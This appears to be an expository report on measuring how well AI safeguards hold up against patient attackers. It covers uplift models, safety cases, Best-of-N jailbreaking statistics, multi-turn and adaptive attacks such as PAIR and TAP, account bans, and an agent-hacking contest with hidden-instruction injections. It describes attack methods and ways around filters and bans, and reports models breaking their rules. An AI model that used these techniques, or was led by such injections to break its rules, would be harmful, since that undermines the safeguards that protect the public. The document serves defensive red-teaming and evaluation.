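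The developer first measures how long the safeguards delay an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to the harm, and red-teamers try to get them answered. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a delay to their recorded time. A separate team finds out how long that delay should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

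These measurements go into what Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts that novices make each year, and D is the damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

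Only p(t) depends on the assistant. Experts estimate it for a world without the assistant, and use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate it for an assistant without safeguards. The red-team results then give the curve for the protected assistant. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

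The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) days later. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Suppose, for illustration, that novices make ten attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half lasting 60. They make four requests a day, and the red team finds that getting each answer takes a quarter of a day of evasion. The safeguards then double the time the work takes, so a novice who persists for 60 days gets only as far as they would in 30 with an unprotected assistant.

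| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 30 days | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Chance of success after 60 days | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If each success causes $1 billion in damage, the unprotected assistant adds $500 million a year in expected damage and the protected one adds $100 million. A developer that had set T at $100 million could release the protected assistant, but with no margin. Under the same calculation, the safety claim fails if the red team can get 60 answers in less than 15 days of evasion, or 120 answers in less than 30.

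The model makes six assumptions:

- Novices never succeed in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from any more.

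Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but think developers can make all of them err on the side of caution. That will be hard for the assumptions about attempts, because a published jailbreak helps every novice at once and may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. The model also omits the possibility that an assistant could increase the damage from each success by suggesting a more destructive plan.

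The formula can also make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose evasion took so long that a novice had only a 2% chance after 60 days. That is below the 3% chance with no assistant, so by the formula, the assistant would be protecting the public. But a real novice would probably go back to other tools, so a cautious developer should use whichever of the two chances is higher.

The estimates for the unprotected assistant matter as much as the red-team results, and capability tests provide them only indirectly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure uplift with human users, meaning how much more harm people could do with the model than with conventional tools. Such studies would estimate the first two columns of the table more directly.

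The answer can change after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a forecast that risk will exceed T. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass T, because novices needed time to carry out their plans. If a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days, a month would be too slow. They also assumed that the jailbreak would attract no additional attempts, so the real margin could be shorter.

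### The biology claim, rewritten

With a threshold from the worked example, "the model refuses dangerous biology requests" could become:

> For six months after release, a novice with an ordinary paid account and less than $30,000 will need at least 15 days of work on evading the assistant's safeguards to get useful answers to 60 of 150 set questions about one route to a biological weapon. The novice will need at least 30 days of that work to get useful answers to 120 of them.

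A developer would have to replace the illustrative numbers with its own and define "useful", perhaps as scoring at least half as well as the same model without safeguards. The 150 questions should be fixed before the test but kept from the people who train the safeguards, who could otherwise train the assistant to refuse those questions and little else.

The claim is about novices, but the red-teamers will probably be experts, and an expert's success does not prove that a novice could do the same. The developer should therefore agree beforehand that the claim fails if any red-teamer beats either time limit with the stated access and money. This rule is strict, but it is justified because a novice can copy a technique that an expert has published.

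Six months is much longer than the 30 days each red-teamer needs, so testing has to continue after release. The developer should also state what would end the claim early, such as a new model or the removal of a filter. DeepMind's reviewers made a similar request, because developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities that would invalidate an inability argument.

Under the rewritten claim, one useful answer in an afternoon is not a failure, which is reasonable only if the harm requires many answers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues warn that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. If one answer could be enough, the threshold should be one answer, and the developer would have to defend a much stronger claim.

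### Searching for defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why an argument could be wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle one. A reviewer may start with a vague doubt, such as "something is wrong with the biology questions", and sharpen it into "the questions leave out the hardest step". If an investigation confirms the doubt, the defeater is sustained, and the developer has to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a small remaining risk. If the doubt proves mistaken, the defeater is refuted, and the developer keeps a record for anyone who later has the same worry. The claim counts as unsupported until the defeater is either sustained or refuted.

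A red-team campaign can be organised as a search for defeaters, which are ways an attacker might win. The testers list them before the campaign starts, for example "a user can split a question into harmless-looking parts" or "a user can defeat the filters one at a time". A successful attack confirms the defeater it tests. A strong attack that fails helps to refute that defeater, but gives no evidence against defeaters that nobody tried, as the staged attack on FAR.AI's filters showed.

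Red-teamers can also find defeaters without getting any harmful answers. The example safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones, including that the questions are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the red-teamers are more capable than novices. If the developer estimated that replacing a banned account takes a week, but a red-teamer does it in an hour, every recorded time that includes a ban is too long, and the safeguards are weaker than they appeared in the test.

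Much of the support in the example safety case is expert judgement, which attacks cannot test and other people have to challenge by argument. DeepMind's reviewers did this with the premise that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They cited two accidents as examples of severe harm without stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. It shows that severe harm can happen without stealth, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show how easily a saboteur could cause such harm on purpose.

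Some safety engineers prefer to build the whole argument by listing every reason the claim could be false and refuting each one. This is called eliminative argumentation, and its weakness is that nobody can be sure the list is complete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a list compiled from an earlier safety case, a group brainstorm and the drafting process. Some defeaters on the list remain open, and the paper cautions against reading them as evidence that the case will fail. That is fair, but under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules an open defeater still prevents the case from being complete.

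Testers with limited time have to choose which defeaters to pursue. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be sustained, how much they would damage the argument, and how much work they would take to resolve.

### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Decision-makers might like to hear that a developer is "95% confident" in a safety claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a figure for a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyber misuse. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, because small doubts add up. If the components were independent and each had 95% confidence, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%.

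Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify 99.3% confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. They note that the problem might be smaller where several separate arguments support the same claim. They also propose replacing experts with language models in a Delphi process, in which participants usually revise their estimates after seeing one another's. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that share a mistake could repeat it each time.

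The uplift model has the same problem. If the worked example assumed 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the added damage would double to $200 million and the assistant would fail, even with the same safeguards and red-team results. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful for finding which guesses the decision depends on, but a developer should report the red team's times separately from the estimated damage, so that a reader who rejects the estimate can still use the times.

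A different objection is that developers who write their own safety cases may argue towards the conclusion they want. DeepMind's reviewers warn of confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if the developer starts the case early and is willing to change the system.

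Outside review is a more direct remedy, and it need not take a lot of time. Six outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each worked about one day a week for three months, with little help from the company, and found problems that affected what the case covered. However, they could not find out whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. Barrett and colleagues also recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers", who attack the argument instead of the model.

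Reviewers should see the claim before the campaign begins. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and the choice of attacker is among the most important.

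## How sustained pressure differs from a single attempt

An attacker with weeks to spend can use them in four ways, and each can expose failures that a one-shot test would miss.

| What the attacker does | What a one-shot test misses |
|---|---|
| Repeats an attempt, exactly or with random changes | Requests that the system usually refuses but occasionally answers |
| Lengthens one conversation | Refusals that weaken as the conversation goes on |
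| Revises the attack after each response | Weaknesses that an attacker finds only by studying refusals |
| Learns across sessions and weeks | Techniques that take a long time to find and then work on many requests |

A determined attacker would probably combine all four. Testing them separately is still useful, because a system can withstand one but not another.

### Repeating an attempt

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot that refuses a request today may answer the same request tomorrow. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

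1 − (1 − p)^k.

The value of p varies across the requests in a test set, and a one-shot test gives only the average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of repetition depends on how p varies across requests. Suppose three systems each fail on 1% of requests in a one-shot test, and an attacker then makes 100 attempts at every request.

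| How p varies | Requests broken by 1 attempt | Requests broken by 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Half have p = 2% and half have p = 0 | 1% | 43% |
| One in a hundred always fails and the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

In the middle case, the attacker breaks 87% of the vulnerable half, which is 43% of the whole. The other two cases are the extremes, because when p averages 1%, the success rate after 100 attempts must fall between 1% and 63%. A one-shot test can't show where in that range a system lies. The systems also need different repairs. In the last case, the developer can find the one bad request and fix it, while in the first, every request is slightly unsafe and none stands out.

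Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating each request and counting its successes separately. If c of n attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random N of those attempts would include a success is

1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. With two successes in 100 attempts, for example, a random ten would include at least one success 19% of the time. The formula stops at N = n, so anything beyond the number of attempts actually made is a forecast.

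Repetition also adds nothing if the attempts are all the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts differ only if there is randomness in the attack, or in the target and its defences. If a tester sends identical text to a model that always gives its most probable answer, a hundred attempts amount to one. The paper recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its own main tests the median was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt drew a new response. Many academic tests would do badly on this check. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that most researchers use the model's most probable answer, although chatbots in practice sample their answers at random.

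Grader errors accumulate by the same formula. If a grader wrongly marks 0.1% of safe answers as harmful, then after 100 attempts per request, almost 10% of requests will appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none did. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report many-attempt results separately from single-attempt ones, allow for the grader's error rate, and check apparent successes by hand where possible.

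### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues showed how far repetition alone could go against the leading models of the time. Their program makes small random changes to the characters of a harmful request, sends the result, and tries again until it gets a harmful answer or reaches a limit of N attempts. It does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench and checked the apparent successes by hand, counting any relevant harmful information as a success even if the answer was incomplete.

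Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once, without changes. It answered 41% with 100 altered attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%, and GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000 attempts. The attack also got past the Circuit Breakers defence on 52% of requests. Unlike earlier attacks on that defence, this one needed only the ability to send text and read the reply, so an ordinary customer with enough patience can also get past it.

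With 500 attempts, randomly changing the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as resending the original wording. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. A tester who repeats a real jailbreak once will therefore often fail to confirm it.

The success rate rose smoothly with N, and Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

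−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, so a success rate of 25% becomes 50%, then 71%, then 84%. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

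A power law is slower than the formula for a single request would suggest, because the chance that one request survives shrinks exponentially with each attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference by the spread of p. Easy requests break early and leave the hard ones behind, so the attack slows down. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts would be

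∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

After nine attempts, a tenth of the requests would remain unbroken. If every request had p = 50%, only about one in 500 would. In general, a power law with exponent b appears when the number of requests with p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). One model in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The attack broke every request within the budget, so there were no very resistant requests to slow its progress, and the success rate rose faster than it would under a power law.

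### Forecasting thousands of attempts from a hundred

Few testers can make 10,000 attempts at every request, so most have to estimate the risk at larger k from fewer attempts. Using each request's observed success rate as p in the formula can badly underestimate that risk. If no attempt at a request succeeded during the test, its estimated p is 0, and the formula predicts that no number of further attempts will succeed. But a request with a true p of 1% has a 37% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts.

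Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit one curve to the results of all the requests together. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts this gives a simple rule for moving from n attempts to N:

share unbroken after N ≈ share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α.

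The exponent α comes from the fitted curve, and a small α means many requests are very resistant. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, for each combination of three attacks, two target models and two graders. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 1.25.) The predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as six points, which would make a model look safer than it is. Both targets, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are also well behind current models.

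They also used the method in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. This is closer to what a developer wants to know when a safety claim specifies an attack budget. The estimates were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The second estimate was about a fifth too high, so a developer relying on it would have overstated the system's resistance.

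The best attack can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random character changes did worse on a single attempt than an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts, the random changes did better. At 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack succeeded on 75%, according to one of the two graders. A tester who chose between them using single-attempt results would have discarded the attack that worked better over many attempts.

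In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a power law. In Biroli's model, borrowed from physics, each request has a basic level of safety, and each random alteration adds a barrier of random height that the system has to cross to give a harmful answer. The exponent then rises slowly with the number of attempts. If this is right, fitting a fixed exponent to a small test will underestimate the success rate of a long attack, which would be consistent with the low forecasts in both earlier papers. Biroli reports that results from at most 100 alterations predicted the outcome at 10,000. But the tests used only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a customer of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

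Developers also need to know what happens when many users each ask something slightly different. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured p for each of a few hundred or a thousand queries and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value among up to 90,000 queries. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and extend a straight line relating the top scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.

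Misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error for these worst-query forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts this rough can help a developer find a problem that a small test missed, but they are too imprecise to establish that a system meets a strict threshold.

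The same work shows that a system can be unsafe in the aggregate even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 different queries each had a one in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 86%. A developer with access to the model's internals can measure chances this small with fewer queries than waiting for failures would take. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this through importance sampling, altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often and then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

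All these forecasts assume that later attempts come from the same source as the test attempts. Jones and colleagues say their method does not account for attackers who adjust their queries to the model, and Biroli excludes attacks that build on earlier attempts. The forecasts therefore describe an attacker who keeps trying but does not improve.

### Lengthening one conversation

Each attempt in a Best-of-N attack starts a new conversation, so even a very large number of attempts could miss problems that develop only over a long one. In a long conversation, the model rereads the earlier messages before every reply, and how readily it helps can gradually change. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

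Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. These are some of their results, as shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
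|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Success rates on the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. On all three of Amazon's Nova models, multi-turn attacks had a lower success rate than single prompts, by almost 35 points on Nova Lite. A longer conversation may sometimes help the model resist, perhaps because it provides more evidence of what the attacker wants. A tester who runs only multi-turn attacks could therefore also miss a serious weakness.

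Settings mattered as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning before answering in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn attack success rate by almost 45 percentage points. A result for one mode may therefore be badly wrong for customers who use the other.

Conley and Chang's attackers could change their approach between turns, so the comparison mixes the effect of a long conversation with the effect of a better attack. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could make the same request at the start of a conversation, after ten harmless exchanges, and after a hundred. If the success rate rises, the length alone has weakened the safeguard. This test is also worth running because ordinary users have long conversations too, and the same drift could affect a model's honesty.

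### Revising the attack after each response

A refusal can show an attacker which part of a request to disguise before trying again. Two common programs automate this. PAIR revises one request after each refusal, while TAP tries several rewrites at once, drops the weakest and develops the rest.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran both against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful intents (descriptions of what an attacker wants) in 55 subcategories. For comparison, Franco also used PAP, which rewords a request once to make it persuasive without seeing any response, and six static disguises, such as encoding the text. The study is a single-author preprint that first appeared in June 2026. Franco later added a newer model, Fable 5.1, and a new panel of five grading models, which counted an answer as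 harmful only if at least four agreed. The revised success rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, counting each full run of an attack on one intent as one attempt.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (several rewrites, with feedback) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (one rewrite at a time, with feedback) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP (one persuasive rewording) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
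| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

A software fault stopped the PAIR campaign after 27 of the 55 subcategories for Fable 5, and the campaign covered only 38 for Opus 4.8. Franco describes the Fable 5 figures as a lower bound. That is true of the number of successes, 177, but the success rate could have risen or fallen if the campaign had continued.

A test with only static disguises would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look almost unbreakable. The table exaggerates the gap between the disguises and TAP, because Franco counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt. But even if every success had involved a different intent, the disguises would have worked for only 1% of the intents against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, far below TAP's rates.

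Fable 5.1 is an exception to the rule that feedback helps the attacker. A single persuasive rewording worked nearly as well against it as TAP, so a good one-shot test would have revealed most of the weakness. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which makes it hard to say how much less robust Fable 5.1 is than Fable 5.

These averages hide large differences between requests, as a tester would expect from the arithmetic of repetition. TAP and PAP together succeeded on 8.2% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. Against Opus 4.8 they succeeded on 5.8% of attempts overall but on 26.7% of those about phishing and ransomware, which is the relevant rate for an attacker who wants ransomware.

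Successes also came early. Of the 477 that Franco traces through TAP's steps against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. Franco concludes that further steps gain the attacker little. The data only partly support this, because TAP stopped after three steps, and successes would come early in any attack on a mix of easy and hard requests. The decline shows that the easy requests had run out, but an attacker who needs an answer to a hard one might still get it on the fiftieth step.

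The study also leaves open whether simple persistence would have helped an attacker against Fable 5. That model returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counts only the attempts that got a non-empty response, TAP succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The empty responses are a protection if Fable 5 returns them consistently for the same requests, but if they occur at random, an attacker can get around them by asking again. To find out, a tester would have to run the same attack on the same requests several times.

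### Learning across sessions and weeks

An attacker who comes back the next day can start from what worked the day before. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) simulates a simple form of this with attackers who have a collection of known jailbreaks but no skill at inventing new ones. Bandit algorithms choose which jailbreak to try based on earlier results. Even after the researchers removed the 60 most effective jailbreaks and left only the ten worst, attackers who learned this way succeeded about 50% of the time, averaged over 15 target models, compared with about 20% for attackers who chose at random from the same ten. A test that picks jailbreaks at random therefore underestimates even an unskilled attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

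The simulated attacker only chooses among existing techniques. Over weeks, a skilled team can also invent new ones. Published evidence about campaigns that long is scarce, but they can find failures that many short attempts miss. Suppose it takes 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak and five minutes to use it. A team that shares what it learns could get answers to 60 questions in 105 hours. If a tester instead gave 60 people one question each and ten hours to work on it alone, they would work 600 hours in total, almost six times as long, and might find nothing because nobody worked long enough to discover the technique.

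### Detection and bans

Developers can object that no real attacker gets 10,000 attempts, because providers watch for abuse and close accounts. Beyer and colleagues similarly argue that sending many very similar prompts creates a suspicious pattern that a provider can filter, so an attack that needs fewer, better prompts may be more practical even if each one takes more work to prepare.

How much protection this gives depends on p. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a chance d of a ban. An attacker who keeps trying will succeed before the ban with probability

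p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If d is 10%, an attacker with p = 1% succeeds 9% of the time, while one with p = 20% succeeds 71% of the time. Bans are therefore a strong defence against blind repetition but much weaker against an attacker who starts with a good technique. They are also weaker if accounts are easy to replace. With ten accounts, the attacker with p = 1% would succeed about 62% of the time, assuming the provider doesn't link the accounts and p is the same on each.

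An attacker can also keep the number of suspicious prompts low by practising elsewhere. FAR.AI prepared its staged attack entirely on a stand-in system, and the attack then succeeded on a third of requests. Bans don't stop someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, so closing it would punish the wrong person.

The objection is fair when the safety claim covers the whole product, including monitoring, but then the monitoring needs testing too. Franco did not test monitoring, and Conley and Chang tested models without the filters of a finished product, so neither study measured how long a real attacker's account would have lasted. A developer who wants to count bans toward the safety claim should leave them on during the campaign, or add the delay that each ban would cause, as in the example safety case.

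## Choosing the attackers, their access and their budget

Once a developer has settled on the claim to test, someone has to choose the attackers, what they can see and know, and how much they can spend. These choices determine how strongly a failed attack supports the claim, because a team can also fail for lack of skill, time, or a way to see why its attempts aren't working.

### How much of the system attackers can see

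Access comes in roughly three levels.

| Access | What attackers get | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system's replies | Closest to what a customer has | Attackers learn little from a refusal |
| Outputs with scores | Replies, plus numbers such as the model's word probabilities or a filter's confidence | Attackers can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt | Scores can reveal the model's size and design |
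| Full access | The model's internal activity, its gradients and the filters themselves | Widest range of attacks | Someone could copy the model or leak its weaknesses |

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Nasr and colleagues count the middle level as a kind of black-box access, so anyone reading "black-box" in a report should check whether the attackers saw scores.

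Seeing a filter's scores can help an attacker a lot. Suppose the filter blocks every request that it scores above 0.5 for danger. An attacker who sees the scores knows to keep working on a request that scored 0.51 rather than one that scored 0.99, but the two look the same to an attacker who sees only refusals.

Developers often give testers more access than real attackers would have. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this as a precaution that makes estimates of risk err on the high side. The report compares it to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its computer network and often lets them start from inside part of it. Extra access also makes up for some of the difference in time between a few testers and thousands of users.

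If testers fail even with deeper access than real attackers would have, real attackers will probably fail too. But if testers succeed, that doesn't refute a claim about customers who see only the model's replies. To test that claim, testers can use their deeper access to find a weakness and then try to exploit it from an ordinary account.

Extra access helps only if attackers can use it well. Gradient attacks need full access, but Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable against language models. One common version sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of about 20 word fragments. A team with full access that ran only this attack could easily do worse than a person typing into a chat window.

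Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests for dangerous capabilities, where the case for deep access is simpler because the access helps testers find things the model can already do. In a safeguard test, deep access may also make the attacker stronger than the one in the threat model, so testers have to report which results depended on that access.

Developers worry that outside testers could leak trade secrets or working attacks. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by letting testers study the model through an interface on the developers' servers, or by inviting them to work on site.

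### What attackers should know about the defence

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key in minutes after a leak, but replacing the system takes much longer. Security researchers still follow this principle. Nasr and colleagues apply it to language models by recommending that companies tell human attackers about every defence in the system.

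The principle suits chatbots because their designs are hard to hide. Attackers can infer a lot about them from the pattern of refusals, employees change jobs, and companies publish papers about their safeguards. If a defence works only while attackers don't know about it, a single leak could make it useless.

The safety claim should rest on the result from a team that knows the design, because nobody can predict how long the design will stay secret. Developers can fairly object that most real attackers have no design documents and that secrecy slows them down. In tests of MELON, the search attack did a little better when the attacker knew how the defence worked. A developer that wants credit for secrecy could also run a second team that doesn't know the design and report both results.

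Nasr and colleagues did not follow their own advice in their contest, where they hid the models' names and did not tell contestants whether a defence was running. The contestants still beat every challenge, so withholding this information did not weaken the conclusion. If they had failed, readers could not have told whether the cause was strong defences or the contestants' lack of information.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of information a developer could share about its safeguards. The first is a list of the safeguards and their known weaknesses. The second adds how the filters work, the thresholds at which they block a request, and their error rates. The third adds direct access to the filters and the data used in refusal training. A safeguard campaign probably needs at least the second level, since attackers can't tailor an attack to a filter they know only by name. Attackers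 also need time to use the information, and Charnock and colleagues note that detailed documents are less useful to a team with only a few days.

### The loop that adaptive attacks share

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes attempts, scores each one by how close it came to success, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it generates the next ones. The loop repeats until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

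Both people and programs follow the loop. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people wrote an injection, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it read it, and revised their best attempts. Static attacks have no update step, and neither does Best-of-N jailbreaking, which keeps making random changes regardless of earlier results.

The scoring step is the hardest to design. If an attacker records only success or failure, and every attempt so far has failed, all the attempts get the same score and the search is no better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues had a second model comment on each attempt and rate it from 1 to 10, so the search could build on partial successes.

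The reinforcement-learning attack updates the attacking model itself, so the model gradually specializes in one target. Nasr and colleagues gave it 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. Against Data Sentinel, it did badly at first because the target immediately refused its simple proposals. Midway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. A tester who stopped before then would have seen no progress and might have concluded that more training was pointless.

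### Who should attack

A static collection of known attacks is the cheapest option, and testers can rerun it after every change to the system to check that old flaws have not returned. But developers can train a system on the same attacks, so a good result on a public collection may reflect only that training.

Automated search and reinforcement learning can attack every request in a test set around the clock, and another team can repeat the run, but someone still has to adapt the program to the defence. A single run can also be misleading. Nasr and colleagues saw such varied results from their search attack that they expect several independent runs to do significantly better. Most runs levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, well below the limit of 800, so a tester with queries left should probably start new runs rather than extend old ones.

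Human experts can invent kinds of attack that nobody has programmed and notice odd weaknesses in a defence, but they are slow and expensive, and their skill varies widely. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans still routinely succeeded where automated attacks failed, although the team's own search program did better than two of the three people who attempted every shared scenario. Attacking programs improve along with the models that run them, so a tester should repeat the comparison rather than assume that people will do better.

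A public contest brings in more people than a company could hire, and with them more ideas. In the public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers, participants found a universal jailbreak that the invited testers had missed. But the organisers don't control how hard anyone works, and they can't easily share confidential design documents with thousands of strangers.

### Gray Swan's contest

Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, held a contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as databases and online shops. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest as the largest public one of its kind up to that time. The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

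The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a rule for the agent to follow and a precise definition of success. For example, an agent handling medical records had to keep each patient's file from other patients, and an agent selling insulin had to respect a legal limit on its price. The organisers released the scenarios in four weekly waves. Contestants could attack an agent by talking to it or by hiding instructions in material it read, and they did not know which of 22 models they faced. An automated judge ruled on each submission quickly, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

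Almost 2,000 people in the contest made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every kind of behaviour tested. The contest's main measure was the share of user sessions that contained a success, which averaged 12.7%. That share was 27.1% for hidden instructions and 5.7% for direct conversation, so a developer who tested only conversations would have greatly underestimated the risk.

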